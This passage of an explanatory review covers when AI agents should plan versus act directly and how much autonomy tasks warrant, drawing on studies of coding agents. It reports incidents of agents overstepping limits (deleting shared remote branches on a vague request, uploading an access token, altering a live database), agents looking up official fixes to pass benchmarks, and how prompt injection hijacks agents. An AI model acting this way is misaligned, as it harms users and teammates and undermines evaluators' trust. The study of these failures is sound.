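# When an AI agent should plan first, when it should act directly, and how much autonomy each kind of task warrants

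## How an agent works, and the two decisions it poses

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a web search, a file edit or a shell command. Coding agents like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read a body of code, change it and run its tests. Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use.

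Anyone who builds or uses an agent must decide how much it should think before it acts and which actions it may take without someone's approval. Most of the evidence on both decisions comes from programming, where tests often show quickly whether an agent succeeded and version control can undo many of its mistakes. Other kinds of work often lack both quick tests and an easy way to undo mistakes.

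### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the person's message, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output, called the observation, to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then chooses its next step based on the observation. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

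Anthropic gives a worked example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same loop that runs Claude Code. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model writes a one-line report. The model chose each step based on the result of the previous one, without a plan laid out beforehand.

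Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the tool calls, keeps the history and enforces permissions. The model only produces text. When that text requests an action, such as changing a file or sending a command to a server, the harness can carry out the request or hold it back. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with a permission layer that classifies each action on the agent's workspace as allow, ask or deny.

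The history grows with every call, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run nearly fills the window, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary. Instructions from early in the conversation can get lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A plan made early in the run can be lost the same way. The harness that Fan and colleagues built guards against this by storing the plan separately and adding it to the model's input on every later turn.

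### Three ways to organise the loop

A plan is an explicit description of several future steps, written before the agent takes them. Direct action means choosing and taking the next step without first writing or revising a plan. Replanning means replacing or revising a plan after carrying out some of it. By these definitions, an agent can write a page of reasoning before it acts and still be acting directly, as long as the reasoning covers only the next command.

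**Reasoning before acting.** *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model write a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, then take an action, read the observation and think again. The paper expands the set of actions open to the agent, *A*, to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from *A* can affect the environment and returns an observation. A thought comes from *L* and doesn't affect the environment; it is only added to the context that the model reads at its next step. A thought might set out a plan for the whole task or just note that a cupboard was empty.

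For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action. For longer tasks in simulated homes and shops, they let the model decide when to write thoughts, and expected few of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages, adding thoughts to actions raised accuracy only slightly, from 25.7 to 27.4 percent. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct had only one or two worked examples in its prompt but beat earlier systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. One frequent failure was that the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

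ReAct's prompting method is now largely historical. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that its gains on tasks like ALFWorld came from worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, not from alternating thought and action. Newer models trained for long reasoning also do internally some of the reasoning that ReAct made models write out, which is why *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) covers only models without that training. The loop itself is still in use, for example in Fan and colleagues' 2026 harness, which is built on a cycle of reasoning, action and observation.

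**Planning everything, then executing.** *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design in which one model, the planner, turns the request into a complete list of steps before any tool runs. An executor then carries out the steps. The executor can be a smaller, cheaper model or ordinary code, so the expensive model may run only once. In the simplest version, the agent keeps to its list whatever happens, but designers can add a replanning step for when something fails.

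A fixed list also has a security benefit. Web pages and emails can carry hidden instructions that hijack an agent when it reads them, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent finished its plan before it opened the page, those instructions cannot add a step, though they can still corrupt the text that one step passes to the next. Replanning weakens this protection because the planner may then read material from an attacker.

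One early surprise can invalidate every later step in a fixed list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends ReAct for exploratory work, where each result determines the next step, and plan-then-execute for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools. It also describes a hybrid in which a ReAct loop works through each step of a high-level plan.

A plan constrains an agent less when it is only in the prompt than when the harness dispatches it step by step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) tested an ordinary ReAct loop that had the plan in its context but was not required to follow it. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, only 12 to 25 percent of runs carried out the declared steps in order, depending on the model. On WebArena's web tasks, 42 to 68 percent did. Agents generally followed short plans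 more reliably than long ones. These figures come from an automatic matching rule that may have missed some steps agents carried out, though it leniently allowed extra actions between steps.

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) treats planning as a choice that recurs throughout the task. At each step, a variable *d* equals 1 if the agent writes a new plan and 0 if it keeps the one it has. The agent can plan every *k* steps, or the model can decide at each step whether to write a plan before acting. If *k* = 1, the agent plans before every action. If *k* is longer than the task, it plans once and then executes. If *d* is always 0, it never plans.

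Paglieri and colleagues call ReAct an "always-plan" strategy. The label fits loosely, since many ReAct thoughts concern only the next action. Codex lets the model decide when to plan, and the built-in tools Bolin lists include one for updating the task plan.

### Deliberation and authorisation

All three designs address deliberation, which is how much the agent thinks before its next action. Authorisation concerns who must agree before that action runs. The formal distinction Yao and colleagues drew between thoughts and actions helps to separate these two questions. A thought takes time and computing power but changes nothing outside the model's context, so nobody needs to approve it. An action can delete a file or send a message, so the authority for it has to come from the people responsible, not from the agent's own reasoning.

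Approval also does not make a badly chosen command correct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, observes that a workflow may let an agent carry on while its errors accumulate. It concludes that whether an agent is permitted to act and whether it acts reliably need to be assessed separately.

Current products offer separate controls for the two decisions. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, an effort setting controls how deeply the model reasons within each response, while a permission mode controls whether the agent must ask before using its tools. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent investigates, proposes a plan, and waits for the user to accept it before editing files. After accepting a plan, the user can still choose whether to approve each edit by hand or have a second model review the edits.

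The table shows the four combinations for a single task, upgrading an outdated software library throughout a company's code.

| | No person approves individual actions | A person approves every action |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent plans at length** | It writes a twelve-step upgrade plan and carries it out overnight in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its actions can reach. | It writes the same plan, then waits for an engineer's agreement before each edit and command. |
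| **The agent acts directly** | It changes the version number, runs the tests and repairs whatever breaks, with nobody watching. | It improvises in the same way, but an engineer reads and approves each command before it runs. |

Outside programming, *Osprey* (2025) describes a framework for controlling particle accelerators in which the agent generates a complete plan before it calls any tool. Operators can then approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine. They can switch this approval on or off while the system is running, and the agent plans first either way.

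A written plan makes review easier because the reviewer can see the whole course of action at once. But planning and review can each happen without the other, since an agent can write a plan that nobody reads, and an engineer can refuse a command that isn't part of a plan.

### The deleted branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log that involves both decisions. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a delete command.

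A branch is a separate line of work in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Teams often keep the main body of code on a main branch and create other branches for individual features. The request was routine, because deleting a feature's branch once the work is complete is common advice, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Delete a Git Branch Both Locally and Remotely* explains.

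A programmer may have a local branch on their own machine and a remote branch of the same name on a server that the whole team shares. Git treats them as separate objects, so deleting the local branch does not delete the remote one, according to Linuxize's *How To Delete a Local and Remote Git Branch*. The command `git branch -d <name>` deletes a local branch, while `git push origin --delete <name>` deletes the branch on the server, which is usually labeled "origin".

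Git refuses to delete a local branch whose work exists nowhere else unless the programmer forces it. By default, it makes no comparable check before deleting a remote branch. A mistaken local deletion affects one machine, and the programmer can often repair it with the reflog, Git's record of recent changes on that machine. Tower, a maker of Git software, recommends this method. A remote deletion removes the shared branch for everyone, including colleagues with unfinished work on it, and recovery depends on somebody still having a copy.

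Anthropic lists the case among those its automated reviewer should block, because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. Anthropic attributes the incident to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. The same log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a live database.

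Listing the branches was harmless because it changed nothing; only the final tool call was dangerous. Anthropic does not report whether the agent wrote a plan first or how many branches it tried to delete. More deliberation might have revealed that both "old" and "branches" were ambiguous, but it could not have given the agent permission to remove work that might belong to other people.

Time matters to both decisions, because another round of planning or a question to the user causes delay, and an agent that pauses at every step may not be worth using. Uncertainty matters because the agent had to infer from four words which branches the user wanted deleted and whether the request covered the server. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action's effects. It matters because a mistake on one programmer's machine is easier to undo than the loss of a branch that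 a whole team relies on.

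## When another round of planning is worth its cost

An agent that stops to plan uses time and computing power it could have used to act, and it may then do what it would have done anyway. The general rule from metareasoning, the study of how a reasoner should decide what to think about and for how long, is that an agent should deliberate only while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and computing power used. Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is the classic treatment of this rule.

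### The value of a computation

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the rule to language models. Suppose an agent has beliefs *b* about its situation. If it acted now, it would take the action *a* with the highest expected utility *U* under those beliefs. A computation *c*, such as another page of reasoning, may change the beliefs to *b′*, and a different action may then look best. The value of the computation (VOC) is the expected gain from choosing with the new beliefs, minus the cost of the computation:

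VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b′*)] − maxₐ *U*(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*)

The E stands for an average over the beliefs the agent might end up with, weighted by their likelihood. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value. If none has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a coding agent knows two possible repairs for a bug and has time to try only one. It gives the first repair a 60 percent chance of working and the second 50 percent. Further thought has a one in four chance of raising its estimate for the second repair to 80 percent, and a three in four chance of lowering it to 40 percent. The agent would switch to the second repair only if the estimate rose, so thinking raises its overall chance of success from 60 percent to 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 65 percent. If fixing the bug is worth $100, those five percentage points are worth $5, and the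 agent should think if thinking costs less than that. If further thought could never lift the second repair above 60 percent, it would be worth nothing, because the agent would apply the first repair whatever it learned.

### Deciding whether to think also takes thought

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that followed the rule strictly would have to decide whether the estimate was worth making, then whether that decision was worth making, and so on without end. Even without this regress, finding the best sequence of computations usually takes far too long.

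*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) examines how an agent should divide its limited resources between metareasoning, which is thinking about how to solve a problem, and solving it. Metareasoning can bring large gains, but it uses resources that the agent then can't use on the solution.

In practice, an agent can use an approximate rule that takes almost no computation to apply. Its designers do the computationally intensive work during training, so the agent only has to recognise what kind of situation it is in.

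Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained such a rule by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error. Their agents, which were not language models, each had a fast neural network that mapped the current situation straight to an action and a slower search algorithm that planned ahead using a perfect model of its world. Every action took one unit of time, and planning *k* steps ahead took another 0.5*k*. A controller used the fast network's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own recent choices to select between reacting at once and making a short, medium or long plan. Reading those signals required no search, so the regress stopped there.

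The learned controller beat every fixed strategy in all five of Labiosa and Hanna's movement and navigation tasks. In a box-pushing puzzle, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, it averaged 24.3 units of time, compared with 44.7 for the best strategy that always planned and 133.0 for always reacting. The controller planned less when they raised the penalty for planning or added random noise to the agent's movements. A little noise raised the share of immediate reactions from about 45 to 70 percent, mostly by replacing long plans, in which errors have more time to build up. In another experiment, the fast network learned from the planner's actions until it could act without the planner, and the controller stopped using the planner.

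The overhead is much larger when the controller is a large language model. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose controller goes through four stages before it assigns any work: it assesses the run's findings so far, proposes options, evaluates which is worth the budget it would use, and writes the instructions. They compared it with a simpler agent that chose each next job in a single model call. Both agents had the same workers, and the controller's calls counted against the same budget.

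On ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read, the elaborate controller scored lower than the simpler agent at small budgets and higher at large ones. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8, it scored 56.6 percent against the simpler agent's 62.7 at 400 model calls, and 67.2 against 65.3 at 1,200. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the elaborate controller rose from 64.1 to 71.5 percent over the same range, while the simpler agent stayed near 64 and stopped after using about 18 percent of its largest budget. The two agents also stored their history differently, so extra deliberation may not explain the whole gain. But the elaborate controller's weaker results at 400 calls suggest that a short task can end before this much metareasoning helps enough to justify the calls it uses.

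### The planning advantage and the cost of a plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, first released in September 2025 and revised in February 2026, Paglieri and colleagues adapt the cost-benefit rule to an agent that may already have a plan. They define the planning advantage as the expected gain in task value from making a new plan instead of continuing with the present one:

*A*<sub>plan</sub>(*c*<sub>t</sub>) = E[*V*(*c*<sub>t</sub>, *p*<sub>t</sub>) − *V*(*c*<sub>t</sub>, *p*<sub>t−1</sub>)]

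Here *c*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's context at step *t*, *p*<sub>t</sub> is the new plan and *p*<sub>t−1</sub> is the existing one. *V* is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given plan. The average is over the plans the model might write. An agent that already has a good plan has little to gain from another, even on a hard task.

The cost of planning has three parts:

*C*<sub>plan</sub> = *C*<sub>tokens</sub> + *C*<sub>latency</sub> + *C*<sub>noise</sub>

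Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Paglieri and colleagues treat the token cost of planning as proportional to the length of the plan.

**Latency** is the time the agent spends planning while a user waits or, for a robot, while its surroundings keep changing. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a robot's replanning requests include its recent observations, records of failures and messages from other agents. The prompt grows as the task goes on, so each new plan takes longer and its timing becomes harder to predict. The paper proposes giving every replanning call a token limit and a deadline.

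Delay matters in office work too. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) prices a user's waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. In one set of runs on command-line tasks, waiting made up over 80 percent of the total cost at every setting. This assumes the user does nothing else while the agent works, so it overstates the cost of waiting for someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

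**Instability**, or noise, is the harm an agent does to its own work by changing course too often. Paglieri and colleagues write it as *C*<sub>noise</sub> = *k* · *f* · (1 − *Q*), where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans and *k* is a constant. Frequent planning does little harm if the plans are excellent, but if they are mediocre the agent keeps abandoning half-finished subgoals. The researchers offer the formula as a way to think about this harm and did not estimate *k* or *Q*.

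Plans also lose value as the agent acts and its surroundings change, which Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. A detailed plan gives clearer guidance but goes out of date sooner. In chess, the intention to control the centre can stay useful through many of the opponent's replies, while a specific sequence of moves may no longer work after the next one. Inaccurate planners and volatile environments also make plans go out of date sooner. The expected benefit of replanning therefore grows with time and jumps after a surprise.

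In an example with invented numbers, one task is to upgrade a software library throughout a company's code, and the other is to correct the wording of an error message. Success on either is worth 10 units, and each new plan subtracts 0.5.

| | Library upgrade | Error message |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without a new plan | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Chance of success with a new plan | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Gain (difference × 10) | 1.5 | 0.1 |
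| Cost of planning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Net value of planning | +1.0 | −0.4 |

The agent should plan the upgrade but make the small edit directly. With these values, planning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Higher stakes lower that threshold. If the edit were worth 100 units, the same one-point improvement would be worth 1 unit, which is enough to justify planning.

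Once the agent has its upgrade plan, a second plan of equal quality would add nothing and still cost 0.5. Suppose a test then shows that the new version of the library no longer includes a function the company relies on. If the existing plan now has only a 0.40 chance of success and a new one would have a 0.75 chance, replanning gains 3.5, well above its cost of 0.5.

A real agent doesn't know these probabilities. Instead of having it calculate the planning advantage, Paglieri and colleagues test how well different planning habits work and then train a model to judge when to plan.

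### How often an agent should plan

Their first experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, without further training. The researchers told it never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan every *k* steps, with *k* set to 2, 4, 8 and so on. They ran each version on 100 randomly generated instances of two tasks.

The researchers designed one task, a graph search, to isolate planning under uncertainty. The agent moves between connected points towards a target but sees only the connections near its current position, so it keeps discovering new areas and dead ends. The other task was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. Some of Crafter's 22 achievements require a long chain of earlier ones.

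Performance peaked at intermediate planning frequencies in both. In Crafter, the model scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Constant planning used about 38,800 tokens per game, compared with 11,500 for planning every four steps and 560 for never planning. Planning every four steps therefore scored only 0.036 points higher than never planning, but used about twenty times as many tokens. Whether that gain is worth the extra tokens depends on the value of the task, as in the example above. Planning at every step can't be justified this way, since it used more tokens than planning every four steps and scored lower.

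In the graph search, Paglieri and colleagues counted how often an agent returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most, which suggests that constant planning does harm because the agent keeps changing its plan. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. A moderate amount of planning seems to have made behaviour more consistent.

The best planning frequency varied with the model and the task. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at the graph search when it never planned or planned about once, perhaps because the puzzle was easy enough to solve without plans. In Crafter, constant planning hurt Gemini partly because the model sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it was trained to use for private reasoning. Planning helped only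 moderately on a set of text adventures, and the results were noisy. These exceptions fit the cost-benefit account, but they don't support recommending a particular value of *k* for other work.

Paglieri and colleagues found that telling models to plan only when necessary was unreliable. The models often defaulted to always planning or never planning, so the researchers turned to training.

### Training an agent to choose

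Researchers trained the 8B Llama model in two stages. First they fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 1,024 games of Crafter played by the 70B model. The larger model had planned at a regular interval of between 2 and 12 steps in each game, using a variety of planning styles, so the smaller model saw examples of how to write a plan and how to keep following one. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller model for progress in the game. To separate the effects of the two stages, they also trained versions without the examples and versions that never wrote plans.

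| Model and training | When it plans | Score | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no further training | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 8B, examples only | never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, examples only | when it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | when it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples and reinforcement learning | never | 0.298 | 878 |
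| 8B, examples and reinforcement learning | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The fully trained 8B model slightly outscored the best 70B version while writing 85 percent fewer tokens. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because the 8B model had also been trained on Crafter and the 70B model had not. A fairer comparison is between the two 8B models that went through both training stages. The model that could plan scored 0.387, compared with 0.298 for the model trained on the same games with the plans removed.

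Without the examples, the agent that learned to plan wrote over 10,000 tokens per game and scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of an agent that learned only to act. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows, and this model apparently showed no good planning to strengthen.

Both kinds of training left room for improvement. According to another language model used as a judge, the fully trained agent completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 percent for good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. After training on examples alone, the figures were 16 and 35 percent. Some failures were unrelated to when the agent planned. In one game, it made a sound plan to craft an item but didn't check that the furnace it needed was within reach.

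When the researchers penalized the agent for every token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score barely changed. They suggest that with enough practice, an agent builds some of its planning into how it ordinarily chooses actions. Labiosa and Hanna's controller similarly stopped calling its planner once its fast network performed as well as the planner.

Written plans were still useful for steering the trained agent. People wrote it high-level plans, such as going east to find iron, then placing a crafting table with a furnace beside it. With this help it mined a diamond and completed the game after about 20 attempts, something no agent managed alone. The model that had learned only from the examples followed such plans less reliably.

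These results all come from small or older models in games and puzzles, and every environment paused while the agent thought, so delays carried no penalty. An agent that has never practised in a company's codebase may also keep needing explicit plans for longer than one that has played thousands of rounds of Crafter.

### Overthinking

Paglieri and colleagues suspect that constant planning also leads to overthinking, a problem that other researchers had already described in coding agents. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define it as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They examined 4,018 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and found three recurring patterns:

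- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent writes ever more elaborate plans and makes little progress on the task.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- **Premature disengagement:** it ends the task because it predicts an outcome that it hasn't checked.

A language model scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, with no information about whether the run had succeeded. Its scores agreed closely with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs. Higher scores were associated with fewer solved issues, and models trained for long reasoning scored nearly three times as high as the others. The link between scores and solved issues is a correlation, and a hard issue could cause both long deliberation and failure.

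In the same study, more reasoning could still help, but a second attempt achieved most of the gain for less money. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0 percent of issues at low reasoning effort for $400, and 29.1 percent at high effort for $1,400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3 percent for $800.

Later surveys describe a similar curve for reasoning in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to reason too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. The literature review in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable. It also describes underthinking, where a model drops promising lines of thought too early.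 In one study, wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than right ones because the model kept switching approach. An agent that replans at every step can waste effort in a similar way.

Stronger models also have this problem. *CCTU* (2026), which tests tool use under complex constraints, found that most models improved with thinking mode on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. It attributes these exceptions largely to overthinking. In one case, a model tried to infer alternative locations instead of using those in the question, and never found the information it needed.

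### Reasoning effort in newer agents

Many current models have an effort setting like the one in Anthropic's Agent SDK. Higher effort can make an agent plan more, but it also changes how much the agent checks its work and how many tools it calls. Experiments with this setting therefore test the general rule about deliberation more directly than the value of written plans.

In the broadest recent test, published in October 2026, Sun and colleagues compared effort levels across eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the largest GPT-5.6 model at extra-high effort solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, and in a smaller set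 of repeated runs, reversals occurred at about the rate expected by chance. The eight failures are therefore weak evidence that more effort makes a model worse at a given problem.

The evidence on cost is stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro, another collection of software issues, the comparison included only tasks that the same GPT-5.6 model solved at every effort setting. Extra-high effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and the number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case across all models and tests, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that both could solve. The models did not stop early on easy tasks.

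Switching reasoning off was also expensive. On tasks that it solved at every setting, the smallest GPT-5.6 model made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning because it reread the growing history on every extra call. The extremes were poor choices here, as they were for planning frequency in Crafter, but never reasoning wasted money rather than lowering the score.

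At higher effort, the agents also spent more steps checking their work, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the largest GPT-5.6 model looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent after Sun and colleagues removed that history and restricted internet access, so some of the apparent benefit of extra reasoning had come from looking up the answer.

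When the models chose their own effort level from the task description, their choices had no consistent advantage over random ones. Paglieri and colleagues had similar trouble with prompts to plan only when necessary. It worked better to start at the lowest effort and try again at the highest if the result failed a correctness check. For every model on every test, this procedure succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort. For the largest GPT-5.6 model on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 83.0 to 88.6 percent while cost fell by 17.4 percent. However, four of the eight models cost more on that test under this procedure. The procedure also gives the agent a second attempt that the fixed setting lacks, which probably explains part of its success. It also needs a reliable check from outside the agent. Programmers often have tests that provide one, but people in many other jobs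 have no equivalent.

### Learning to skip unnecessary reasoning

Training has again done better than prompting. In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to set the effort level before each step of a larger agent's work. For training data, they retried every step of successful runs three times at low, medium and high effort, and labelled each step with the lowest level that reliably reproduced the right action. Finding the way through a complicated site, for example, might need much more thought than opening a known web address.

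Using low effort throughout cut the agent's performance by nearly 20 percent. With the trained selector, the agent used fewer reasoning tokens than at constant high effort, with little loss of success. The largest reduction, 52.7 percent, came on a test of customer-service tasks, where performance improved slightly.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, measured how long a piece of reasoning stays useful. They took successful runs, deleted the reasoning after a certain turn and checked whether the model would still choose the same actions. Some reasoning supported only the next action, while some supported actions several turns later. This comes close to directly measuring how fast plans drift, although much of the deleted reasoning was not strictly a plan.

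Generating new actions for every possible deletion would be slow, so the researchers instead calculated the probability the model assigned to each action in the run, with and without an earlier piece of reasoning. They treated the reasoning as unnecessary if removing it lowered the probability of the current action and all later ones by no more than a set threshold. They then trained a 9B model on the shortened runs and used the same measure during reinforcement learning, so that the agent learned to act directly when its earlier reasoning still sufficed.

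Compared with ordinary training, this reduced reasoning tokens by 32 to 80 percent on four tests, with similar success. The saving was largest in simulated online shopping and smallest in a text game about science experiments. An agent trained this way doesn't stop to calculate whether to think, because training has already shaped that choice. It has something like the approximate rule that answers the regress objection, which takes little computation to apply.

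### Replanning after failure or surprise

An untrained agent can also follow a simple rule for replanning, such as making a new plan only when a call fails. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* on questions that required several database queries or searches. They compared an agent that planned everything first and replanned only after a failed call with one that worked step by step, as in ReAct. They found no statistical evidence that the step-by-step agent was more accurate, even on questions with long or branching chains of queries, and it used two to three times as many tokens.

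They argue that full plans looked brittle in earlier studies because the agents had no way to recover from a failed step. Their own tasks were well defined, though, and they accept that choosing one step at a time may still be better for exploration. In their database tests, a call counted as failed only if it returned no valid result, so a query that returned a valid but wrong answer would not have prompted a new plan.

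When nothing has visibly failed, surprise can be a better trigger for replanning. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that infers what its partner intends to do and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, the agent made about 2 new plans per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps produced 43 plans and a reward of 1,490, while asking a separate language model when to replan produced 119 plans and a reward of 1,480. Other triggers earned higher rewards in some settings, but none did so consistently, and they needed far more plans.

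## What written plans do for coding agents

A well-timed plan helps little if the agent ignores it or the plan is bad. A written plan affects a coding agent by being part of the text in the model's context. If the plan lists "run the existing tests" after "edit the parser", the model is more likely to run the tests after making the edit.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls written plans advisory because the harness puts the plan in the prompt but cannot enforce it. As a run goes on, file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning fill the context. Language models often attend poorly to earlier parts of a long context, so a plan may have less influence on the fiftieth step than on the fifth.

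Who writes the plan also matters. Some harness designers give the agent one fixed workflow for every task. Others have the agent write its own plan for each task, and some researchers have had a stronger model write it.

### Switching a plan on and off

In September 2026, Fan and colleagues tested self-written plans by turning planning on and off in the same harness. With planning on, the harness prompted the model to write a plan before its first action, gave it a tool for updating the plan, and kept the current version in its input. Turning planning off removed the planning instructions, reminders, tool and plan, and left everything else the same.

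The study tested four models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench. Three were different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, and the fourth was the 128-billion-parameter Mistral Medium 3.5. Each cell below gives the result without planning, then with it.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, solved | Cost per issue | Terminal-Bench, solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
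| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success on SWE-bench Verified, the only statistically significant change in success in the table. The model solved 58 more issues with planning, at an extra cost of roughly 60 cents each. Without planning, it tended to give up. Its median run lasted five turns, and 69 percent of its runs ended before it had edited a file. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns and only 28 percent ended without an edit. Much of the benefit seems to have come from keeping the model working long enough to attempt a repair.

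The two strongest models, by contrast, edited the code in nearly every run with or without a plan, but without one they spent much longer checking their work. Planning shortened the median SWE-bench run from 108 to 74 turns for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, mostly by removing checks after the edit. Costs fell by about 30 percent. Perhaps the last item in a plan serves as a signal to stop. Higher reasoning effort had the opposite effect in experiments by Sun and colleagues, with agents spending more steps on checking.

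Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, and the small falls in success are consistent with that. But planning lowered success in five of the six comparisons for the three larger models and left it unchanged in the sixth. With one run per task, none of the falls is distinguishable from chance, but a few of the lost checks may still have been useful. A benchmark also counts only the faults its tests detect.

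The middle-sized Nemotron doesn't fit the pattern neatly. On SWE-bench, it cost more with planning and ended 24 percent of runs without an edit, up from 16 percent. On Terminal-Bench, it solved the same share of tasks with planning for about a quarter less money. Planning there prolonged runs that would have ended too early and cut short the very long ones. Whether the cost rose or fell depended on which kind of run was more common.

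The experiment tested a planning tool rather than thinking ahead in general, because a model could still reason about later steps before choosing an action when the tool was switched off. The experiment also did not measure any value a plan has for a person who reviews it before work begins.

### Measuring whether agents follow a plan

Liu and colleagues studied the fixed plan in the instructions for SWE-agent, a research harness, rather than a plan the agent wrote. The plan has four phases for repairing a bug: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers examined 21,120 runs by four models (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's coding model Devstral-small). They tried eight versions of the instructions, including one with no plan.

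They labelled each action with its phase and calculated a compliance score from three fractions:

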